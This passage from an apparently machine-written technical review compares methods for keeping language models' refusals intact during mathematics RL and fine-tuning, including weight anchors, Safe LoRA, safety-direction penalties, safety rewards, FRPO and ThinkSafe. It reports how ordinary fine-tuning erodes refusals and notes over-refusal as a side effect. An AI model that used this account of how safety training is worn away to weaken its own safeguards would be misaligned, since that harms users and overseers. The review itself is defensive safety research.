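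| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | – | 93.0% |
| ES | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 91.5% |
| ES with weight anchor | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 92.5% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 88.0% |

The anchored model's unsafe rate was 3.8 points lower than the unanchored ES model's, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.1 points. The anchored model's rate was also close to the 10.5% rate of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the chat model in the comparison.

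Only the two ES runs are matched. GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts instead of 30 and generated 19,200 responses instead of 90,000, so the table can't show that a weight anchor is better than a KL penalty. Each method also had only one training seed. An earlier matched pair of ES runs of about 100 steps didn't change results on the test prompts, with or without the anchor. The researchers evaluated those earlier runs on the same 200 prompts. The model that judged the final responses also supplied the training reward.

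The experiment also differed from capability RL on a safety-trained model in both its reference model and its reward. The reference was a reasoning model with weak refusals, and the reward was for safety. The anchor pulled the weights towards this less safe model, yet the result was safer than without the anchor. This finding is evidence about the form of the anchor, but it doesn't show whether an anchor can preserve an aligned model's refusals. A test of that would start from a safety-trained model, reward mathematics, and compare refusals with and without the anchor.

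Latif and colleagues suggest that the anchor helped by preserving the model's internal representation of refusal. They describe a test of this but didn't run it. Another possibility is that the anchor mainly removed random drift, since ES perturbs every weight with noise. If so, the anchor may help much less with GRPO.

### How far ES and GRPO move the weights

Two training methods can reach similar accuracy while moving the weights very different distances. Hoy, Wang and Pan's *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in sequence, using either evolution strategies (ES) or GRPO without a KL penalty. Both methods reached about 75% accuracy on the first task, the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, but ES moved the weights 87 units from their starting point, while GRPO moved them 1 unit.

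Most of the weights' movement under ES was noise. Hoy and colleagues derive a formula for random drift, in which the squared distance the weights move is α²dT/N for learning rate α, d weights, T steps and N noisy copies. With α = 0.00075, four billion weights and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 87 after 100 steps. After all four tasks, or 400 steps, it gives about 173, which matches the measured distance of 173.0.

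A squared-distance penalty would be about 7,600 times as large for the ES model as for the GRPO model at the same accuracy on Countdown, so a value of λ that suits one method would be useless for the other. Applying the same formula to the VibeThinker runs suggests that random drift alone would have moved the unanchored model about 62 units by step 150 and the anchor would have reduced this to about 45. The actual distances are unknown.

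The harm from moving the weights a given distance also depends on the direction. When Hoy and colleagues pushed a trained model further along each method's update direction, its general abilities declined faster in the GRPO direction than in the ES direction or a random one. A distance limit that seems safe in tests with random noise could therefore be too loose for RL.

Larger movement under ES tended to come with more forgetting. Over the four tasks in Hoy and colleagues' experiment, general knowledge scores fell by 3.7 points with ES and rose by 0.8 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in a smaller Qwen model. ES moved its weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO did, and performance on a common-sense test dropped by about 10% from its peak with ES but stayed stable with GRPO. But distance didn't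 predict every result. In Hoy and colleagues' experiment, instruction following improved by 2.2 points with ES and declined by 1.3 with GRPO. Neither study measured refusals.

GRPO also concentrates its changes in a small share of the weights. Hoy and colleagues found that about 88% of the weights moved by no more than 0.00001, and Abdi and colleagues found that close to 95% moved by less than 0.000001. This leaves little random drift for a plain weight anchor to remove, so the anchor would act mostly on changes that the reward produced.

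*Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a squared-distance anchor on the weights with an anchor on the model's predictions. In a single run of each, both kept general knowledge close to its original level. The prediction anchor also maintained task accuracy, whereas the weight anchor prevented almost all useful learning. The paper tested only one strength for the weight anchor, so a weaker one might have done better.

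### Low-rank updates

Restricting updates to a low rank doesn't reliably protect refusals. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the harmless Alpaca instructions, using rank-8 updates to two kinds of attention matrix. The share of harmful requests that drew no recognisable refusal rose from 3.0% to 86.7%. According to *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), earlier research found that LoRA reduces forgetting only to the extent that it also learns less.

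In *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) argue that restricting updates can't preserve safety while a model learns to reason, because reasoning requires longer training and larger weight changes. That is plausible for SFT on long reasoning examples, but less so for GRPO, because Hoy and colleagues found that its updates were small and fairly low in rank.

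Xue and Mirzasoleiman used rank-1 weight updates to teach two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to refuse harmful requests. The models became about as safe as after full fine-tuning and kept nearly all their reasoning ability. Restricting the updates to rank 1 protected reasoning during safety training, but the result doesn't show that it would protect refusals during mathematics training. The result does suggest that refusal can depend on a small number of directions in weight space, which is the idea behind Safe LoRA.

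The number of directions an update changes can matter more than its size. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA produced larger weight changes but smaller shifts in the activations for harmless prompts. The updates overlapped little with the directions the original model used most. A squared-distance penalty on the weights would have discouraged these updates because they were large.

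### Projection towards an aligned model

Safe LoRA repairs an update after fine-tuning. For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one to get V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. By default, these are the released chat and pretrained versions of the same model.
2. Build the matrix C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
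3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the LoRA update ΔW and its projection CΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave the update alone.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. A harmful request counts as answered if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The original model answered 3.0% of harmful requests. Task quality is a conversation score from 1 to 10, except for dialogue summaries, where it is the percentage overlap with a reference summary.

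| Training data | Harmful requests answered, LoRA | Harmful requests answered, Safe LoRA | Task quality, LoRA | Task quality, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

In the first row, the repaired model is almost indistinguishable from the original, which had a quality score of 6.31. The researchers projected every layer, so they may simply have removed most of the update. The dialogue result is more impressive because projecting only about 11% of the layers removed most of the harmful behaviour and kept nearly all of the improvement over the original summary score of 34%.

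It is less clear whether the method works by finding a safety direction. C rescales the update by an amount that depends on the size of V, so it is not a true projection. Hsu and colleagues also tested the exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which produced a slightly less safe model and took about 250 times longer to compute. For a square V with full rank, the exact projection would leave every update unchanged. Some of the benefit could therefore come from shrinking the updates in the selected layers.

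V also contains everything else that changed between the pretrained and chat models, including style and instruction following. The method works best when alignment accounts for enough of that difference. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its layers. On the dialogue task, a small amount of safety data protected it slightly better than projection did. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) got poor results with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model and had to use another one. It concluded that the aligned model must be strong enough for the projection to work.

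*CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part of the update that lies along the estimated alignment directions and shrinks the rest, which a strict projection would discard. That could help in capability RL, where there is no reason to expect useful mathematics updates to lie along the difference between a chat model and a pretrained one.

### Averaging with the safety-trained weights

In the toy model, averaging the trained weights with the reference weights is the same as training for less time, because the average lies on the straight line between the starting and finishing weights. It can still help when training has gone too far. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the toy model solves the mathematics problem 99.98% of the time and refuses the harmful request 4.5% of the time. Averaging its weights equally with the reference lowers the mathematics rate to 97.4% and raises the refusal rate to 48.6%. Mathematics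 falls so little because its logit was far higher than it needed to be.

Hoy and colleagues tested three mixtures of each pair of ES and GRPO models. They saw no sharp drop in accuracy, and some mixtures did better than both originals. Large networks aren't linear, so averaging two good models could have produced a bad one. Accuracy also rose quickly at first along the line from the starting model to the GRPO model. These results suggest that an average could keep much of what RL teaches, but they don't show how much refusal it would recover.

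*SafeMERGE* (2025) combines averaging with Safe LoRA's layer-by-layer approach by merging only selected layers. Either way, developers need a safety test to choose the mixture, and any harmful behaviour the test misses can remain.

### Penalising movement along a safety direction

A further approach anchors part of the model's internal activations. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, add this term to the SFT loss:

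γ × average over selected layers of [(h − h_ref)·s]².

Here h and h_ref are the activations of the model in training and the original model at a given layer, s is a safety direction of length 1, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To find s, the researchers paired 520 harmful prompts with both a refusal and a compliant answer, and took the average difference in activations. The penalty does not restrict activation changes at right angles to s. Kaczér and colleagues had little success penalising activation changes in general, so choosing the direction may be important.

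Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 chat models on 10,000 examples of reasoning about mathematics, code and other subjects. The table gives percentages, and "penalty" means SFT with the safety-direction term.

| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled | Science questions (GPQA) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before | 10.0 | 29.7 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 3B, SFT | 20.3 | 28.6 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
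| 3B, penalty | 10.0 | 25.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 7B, before | 13.3 | 33.3 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 7B, SFT | 25.3 | 35.7 | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| 7B, penalty | 11.3 | 31.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 |

The penalty reversed the loss of refusals in both models. It is harder to tell how much learning the penalty preserved, because SFT had barely improved their reasoning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the safety gain came from making long reasoning less common, which would be a drawback for a developer who wanted the model to reason at length.

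The model could also get around the penalty through layers it didn't cover. In the 3-billion-parameter model, Zhu and colleagues first penalised layers 20 to 26. Movement along the safety direction almost vanished there but persisted in later layers, and safety didn't recover until they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32. For the larger model, penalising five layers was enough, and penalising too many made safety worse.

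They also found that, in the middle and later layers, the direction separating correct from incorrect reasoning pointed slightly away from the safety direction, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.13. This suggests a weaker conflict than the toy model's inner product of −0.6, although the two quantities aren't the same. With an inner product of −0.13, the toy model's refusal rate would fall from 95% to 92%, rather than to 63%.

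The loss of refusals that the penalty corrects doesn't always occur. Among the settings Zhu and colleagues tried, reasoning data weakened safety while preserving reasoning only in these two models, and not in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B. The researchers didn't compare their penalty with other defences under matched conditions or test it in RL.

Other work supports the idea that fine-tuning disturbs a direction linked to refusal. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) found that this direction drifts during instruction tuning, and that constraining the drift reduced the loss of safety while preserving task gains. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) writes the original model's refusal direction back into the weights after fine-tuning. In a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on medical data,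 this cut the success score of GCG, an automated attack, from 31 to 4. But the attack success rate on another adversarial test rose from 1.4% to 2.8%, so restoring one direction didn't improve every kind of refusal.

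## Do safety data and better-prepared references protect more than a penalty?

Safety data probably protect refusals better than a KL penalty on capability prompts, because they make refusal part of what training optimises. Developers can use safety data during capability RL, as an extra reward or a second penalty. They can also use the data beforehand to make the model's safety harder to erode, or afterwards to restore it. Experiments give each approach some support, but most of them used SFT or separate safety training, not runs that also reward mathematics.

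### Rewarding refusals during RL

A safety reward breaks the tie that a mathematics checker leaves between refusing a harmful request and fulfilling it. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* uses a reward with two parts:

- For a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 − (s₁ + s₂)/2, where s₁ and s₂ are harm scores from OpenAI's moderation tool and from the judge of a benchmark called StrongREJECT.
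- For a harmless prompt, the reward is a helpfulness score from a separate reward model, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The training set has 1,000 prompts of each kind. The harmless ones come from OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Without them, a model could earn full reward by refusing everything. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found that SFT on refusals that skip the reasoning raised a small Qwen3 model's refusal rate on harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark from 5.2% to 83.6%.

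Unlike a penalty, a safety reward can make the policy safer than its reference. At the closed-form optimum, a reward of 1 for refusing multiplies the reference's odds of refusal by exp(1/β). If the reference refuses 80% of the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 refuses 99.5% of the time.

Some of the best evidence for mixing safety data into capability RL comes from work on abstention. Shi and colleagues greatly increased abstention by adding unanswerable problems to the mathematics training. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* provides an open recipe for handling harmful requests, but more than half of its prompts concern safety, a larger share than most developers would want in a mathematics run. Rewarding refusal also doesn't guarantee a safer model. MOSAIC's refusal reward made Phi-4 refuse fewer harmful tool tasks.

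### When every response gets the same score

A reward that is the same for every response in a group gives GRPO no learning signal. Suppose the reward is 1 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for complying, and each group has eight responses. A model that refuses 99% of the time will refuse in all eight responses in 92% of groups. That falls to 66% of groups at a refusal rate of 95%, and to 17% at 80%. The safety reward therefore has little effect while the model refuses reliably and a stronger one once refusals start to fail. It works badly for rare failures, because if the model complies once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than one group in 1,000 contains an example to learn from.

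Graded scores avoid exact ties, but the differences between responses can be tiny. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, the Qwen model started with higher, less varied rewards than the Mistral model. Its gradients were smaller, and it needed three passes over the data instead of two. The researchers did not divide by the group's standard deviation. Doing so would have made small wording differences among eight good refusals count as much as the difference between refusing and complying.

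### Safety RL after reasoning training

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared RL with SFT for making finished reasoning models safer. The SFT runs used STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safe reasoning examples from a stronger model. The RL runs used the same prompts with a general-purpose reward model and a KL penalty. The AttaQ and AIR-Bench columns show safety test scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The other columns show the percentage of correct answers.

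| Model | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | GPQA | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 92.0 | 46.3 |
| After SFT | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 91.8 | 46.9 |
| After RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 92.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 96.4 | 74.2 |
| After SFT | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 95.5 | 74.7 |
| After RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 |

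RL made both models safer than SFT did and barely reduced their reasoning scores. The largest drop was 1.2 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But AIR-Bench counts refusals of risky requests, so a model that also refused harmless requests would score just as well.

Jia and colleagues also measured the distilled model's uncertainty after words such as "wait" and "but", where its reasoning often changes direction. RL reduced this uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.09 bits on harmful questions, but only from 3.12 to 3.00 bits on mathematics, where SFT reduced it to 2.73 bits. This fits the idea that RL changed how the model handles harmful requests without narrowing its search for mathematical solutions.

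These runs had no mathematics reward working against the safety reward. They show that safety RL doesn't have to damage reasoning, but they don't show how many safety prompts it would take to preserve refusals during a long mathematics run.

### A KL penalty on safety prompts

A second option is to keep the capability reward as it is and add a KL penalty measured on a separate set S of safety prompts:

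E[r(x, y)] − β KL_D(π‖π_ref) − β_S KL_S(π_ref‖π).

The first two terms are the usual objective on the training prompts D. The third has its own coefficient, β_S, and averages over the reference's responses instead of the policy's. Developers can therefore generate those responses once and reuse them throughout training.

This penalty makes the Pinsker bound useful because training now limits the divergence on harmful requests, where it must be small for the bound to help. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of bound for any set of undesirable outputs. The bound still covers only prompts like those in S, and only on average. Developers would also need to measure the divergence on fresh prompts, since a model can match the reference more closely on its training prompts than on similar ones.

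In the toy model with one mathematics problem and one harmful request, the best update under this objective is 6.25φ_m + 3.75φ_h, so mathematics improves as much as before and refusal stays at 95%. Any β_S above zero gives this optimum, although training could take a long time to reach it if β_S is very small.

Averaging over the reference's responses also keeps the penalty strong after refusals have collapsed. The analysis by Che and colleagues suggests the same for abstention. If the reference refuses 95% of the time and the policy only 1%, the penalty raises the refusal logit with a gradient of 0.94β_S, compared with 0.07β_S for the form used in ordinary RL.

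### Replay and the penalty in SAFE-DRIFT

Replay, also called rehearsal, mixes old examples into the new training data and trains on them by SFT. If the examples are unfiltered responses from the reference, replay minimises the same divergence as the safety penalty on average, but with more noise, because the penalty compares every possible next token and replay uses only the token in the example. If the examples come from elsewhere, replay pulls the model towards a different distribution. That helps if the examples are safer than the reference's own responses, but it can also cause drift.

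Jung and colleagues tested both ideas in SFT, though on different tasks. Their own method instead selects training examples whose combined update improves the new task without much change on a protected set of prompts. For a small update, they solve

minimise g·u, subject to ½uᵀFu ≤ ρ and ‖u‖ ≤ ε,

where g is the gradient of the new task's loss, and u and F are again the weight change and the Fisher matrix, with F now computed on the protected prompts. When both limits bind, the best update points along −(F + αI)⁻¹g, with α chosen to meet the drift limit ρ. The method then looks for training examples that together approximate this update.

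In the replay test, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on programming with the goal of preserving its responses to StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes. Without replay, SAFE-DRIFT improved coding accuracy by 13 points, and three other selection methods improved it by about 12. When StereoSet examples made up 10% or 20% of the data, the gains from those three methods fell to between 1 and 5 points.

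Replay didn't reduce drift either. Divergence on held-out StereoSet text was 0.015 to 0.023 nats per token with replay, compared with 0.010 to 0.013 for the same three methods without it. This is likely because the examples didn't match the model's own behaviour. They contained equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, while the original model preferred the stereotyped version 64.9% of the time. Kaczér and colleagues had much better results from interleaving ordinary instructions and answers, so this is evidence against poorly matched examples rather than against replay in general.

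The KL penalty did better in this test, where the researchers trained the model on medical questions while protecting its scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ, which measures social bias. They combined the penalty with two of the selection methods, LESS and Prismatic.

| Method | Change in medical accuracy (points) | Change in protected scores (points) | Divergence on protected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
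| LESS with KL penalty | +2.1 | +0.7 | 1.97 |
| Prismatic with KL penalty | +3.0 | +0.9 | 1.53 |
| DSIR, no penalty | +3.6 | −8.1 | 4.21 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | +3.4 | −3.5 | 4.00 |

The two penalised models kept their protected scores, while SAFE-DRIFT lost 3.5 points. The differences in medical accuracy are small compared with the variation between runs. The paper presents SAFE-DRIFT as better than methods that preserve behaviour, but on this task that claim holds against replay and not against the KL penalty. On a third task, emotional support, using no penalty did best in validation because the fine-tuning already improved the protected mathematics scores.

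None of these tests measured refusals. Jung and colleagues also warn that their analysis assumes small updates and might not hold for RL, where changes can accumulate. That warning applies more to gradient-based data selection than to a KL penalty, because developers can recompute the penalty at every step.

### Making the safe model harder to erode

Developers can also prepare the model before capability training begins. Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), the method in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, looks for a policy that stays safe even after further training has moved it. Ordinary safety training maximises the policy's own reward. FRPO maximises the lowest reward that any nearby policy Q could earn:

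max over π of { min over Q of E_Q[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) }, subject to KL(Q‖π) ≤ ρ.

Here Q represents the model after some unknown later training, and ρ limits how far that training can move it, on average, over the safety prompts. The worst Q makes bad responses more likely by giving each response a probability proportional to π(y) exp(−r(y)/λ). With this Q, and λ treated as a fixed setting, the quantity to maximise becomes

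−λ ln E_π[exp(−r/λ)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

When λ is large, the first term is close to the ordinary average reward. A smaller λ gives low-reward responses more weight and prepares the model for larger changes.

Suppose model A gives a safe response (reward 1) 99% of the time and a harmful one (reward 0) 1% of the time, while model B always earns a reward of 0.9. Ordinary training favors A, whose average reward is 0.99. At λ = 0.2, the first term is 0.82 for A and 0.9 for B, so FRPO favors B. If A's harmful responses fell to one in 10,000, its first term would rise to 0.997. FRPO thus penalizes rare harmful responses, which later training could make common, more heavily than ordinary training does.

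To choose λ, the researchers first measured how far ordinary fine-tuning moved their models. Most runs produced a divergence of 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, and beyond that range the models stopped being helpful. This gave values of λ between 0.09 and 0.35, and they used 0.2. But the derivation limits the divergence of a whole response, which could reach 30 nats for 100 tokens at 0.3 nats per token. The formal guarantee therefore covers much smaller changes than the ones they tested, so the case for FRPO is mainly experimental.

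The researchers safety-trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 chat models with either GRPO or FRPO, keeping divergence from the reference roughly equal between the two methods. They then fine-tuned these models on Alpaca's harmless instructions or on GSM8K math problems. In both cases, the FRPO models refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench and gave less harmful answers on StrongREJECT. Across 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and other settings, the Mistral model trained with FRPO kept a higher safety reward than the one trained with GRPO.

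The safer models learned about as much. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Mistral scored 56.2% on mathematics with FRPO and 55.5% with GRPO, and both versions scored 24.4% on coding. However, a Llama 3 model trained to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful content outperformed FRPO on safety after the GSM8K fine-tuning, although it started from a different model.

Protection was weaker under later RL. When the researchers used GRPO to make the Mistral models more helpful, responses grew longer and safety declined in every version, including those trained with FRPO. Smaller values of λ preserved more safety but made the models somewhat less helpful. The helpfulness reward favoured detailed answers, which conflict with refusal more directly than correct mathematics does, so mathematics RL may do less damage.

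FRPO and a KL penalty on safety prompts could work well together, because the penalty limits how far the policy moves on those prompts, and FRPO makes movement within that limit less harmful. The FRPO paper didn't test this combination, but it did test FRPO with replay, which mixed the model's own responses to 5% of the safety prompts into GSM8K fine-tuning. This preserved more of the safety reward than either GRPO or a method that targets robustness in weight space.

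### Repair with the model's own answers

If safety has already eroded, developers can try to restore it after capability training. ThinkSafe, the method developed by Lee and colleagues, does this without a stronger teacher:

1. Keep a frozen copy of the reasoning model.
2. Give the copy harmful prompts with an added instruction that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. Give it harmless prompts without the instruction.
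3. Discard any response that a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labels unsafe.
4. Fine-tune the model on the remaining responses, pairing each with its original prompt, without the added instruction.

The method assumes that the model can still detect harm when it complies with a harmful request. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that some reasoning models represent the danger of a request until just before they answer.

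Lee and colleagues use KL divergence to explain why the model's own responses make good training data. Suppose a fraction *a* of the model's responses to a prompt pass the safety filter. Any distribution made up only of accepted responses has a divergence of at least ln(1/*a*) from the model, or 1.2 nats if 30% pass. Keeping the accepted responses in their original proportions achieves this minimum, while using a teacher's responses generally gives a higher divergence. The refusal instruction in step 2 also changes the proportions, so ThinkSafe is guaranteed to stay closer to the model than a teacher would only if that change is small enough.

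The table compares ThinkSafe with SFT on the teacher-written STAR-1 data. All figures are percentages, and the reasoning score is the average of four math and science tests.

| Qwen3 model | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, before | 68.4 | 52.8 | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| 0.6B, STAR-1 | 56.6 | 50.6 | 22.4 | 41.7 |
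| 0.6B, ThinkSafe | 40.4 | 38.0 | 6.4 | 44.0 |
| 1.7B, before | 52.7 | 51.1 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| 1.7B, STAR-1 | 37.4 | 46.6 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| 1.7B, ThinkSafe | 28.7 | 29.2 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

ThinkSafe made both models safer with little over-refusal and lowered reasoning scores by at most one point, but the smaller model still answered 40% of HarmBench's requests harmfully. On that model, Lee and colleagues report that ThinkSafe achieved better safety than GRPO, with similar reasoning, in about one-seventh of the time.

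### Costs and unseen harms

The capability costs below come from different models and tests, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Data needed | Extra computation | Capability cost observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reward during RL | Harmful and harmless prompts, with a way to score responses | Several new responses per prompt, each scored | At most 1.2 points, in a separate safety stage |
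| KL penalty on safety prompts | Safety prompts and stored reference responses | Training passes over stored text, with no new sampling | Small and uncertain, in SFT |
| FRPO before capability training | The same data as ordinary safety RL | Almost none beyond ordinary safety RL | About the same as GRPO |
| ThinkSafe afterwards | Harmful and harmless prompts, and a safety classifier | One round of sampling and a short SFT run | 0.5 to 1 point of reasoning |

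All four depend on their safety prompts to represent harms that developers didn't include. The toy model shows how this can fail if we add a second harmful request that isn't in the safety set and also has an inner product of −0.6 with the mathematics problem. Without safety data, its refusal rate falls to 63% at β = 0.25, as before. The table shows the rate at the optimum when developers apply a KL penalty or a refusal reward of 1 to the first harmful request.

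| Inner product of the two harmful requests | KL penalty on the first | Reward for refusing the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 93% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 87% |
| 0.36 | 63% | 63% |
| 0 | 31% | 4.5% |

Protecting the first request also protects the second well when the two are similar. When they are unrelated, using safety data leaves the second request less safe than using none. To reach the same success in mathematics while protecting the first refusal, training has to move the weights further along φ_m, by 6.25 units instead of 4 under the penalty and by 10 under the reward. That extra movement has its full effect on the second request.

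Real harmful requests in chat probably overlap a good deal, since refusal seems to depend on a few internal directions. FRPO and ThinkSafe also improved safety on benchmarks that didn't supply their training prompts. Tool use is a harder case, and a safety set of only chat prompts could leave an agent's searches and commands unprotected.
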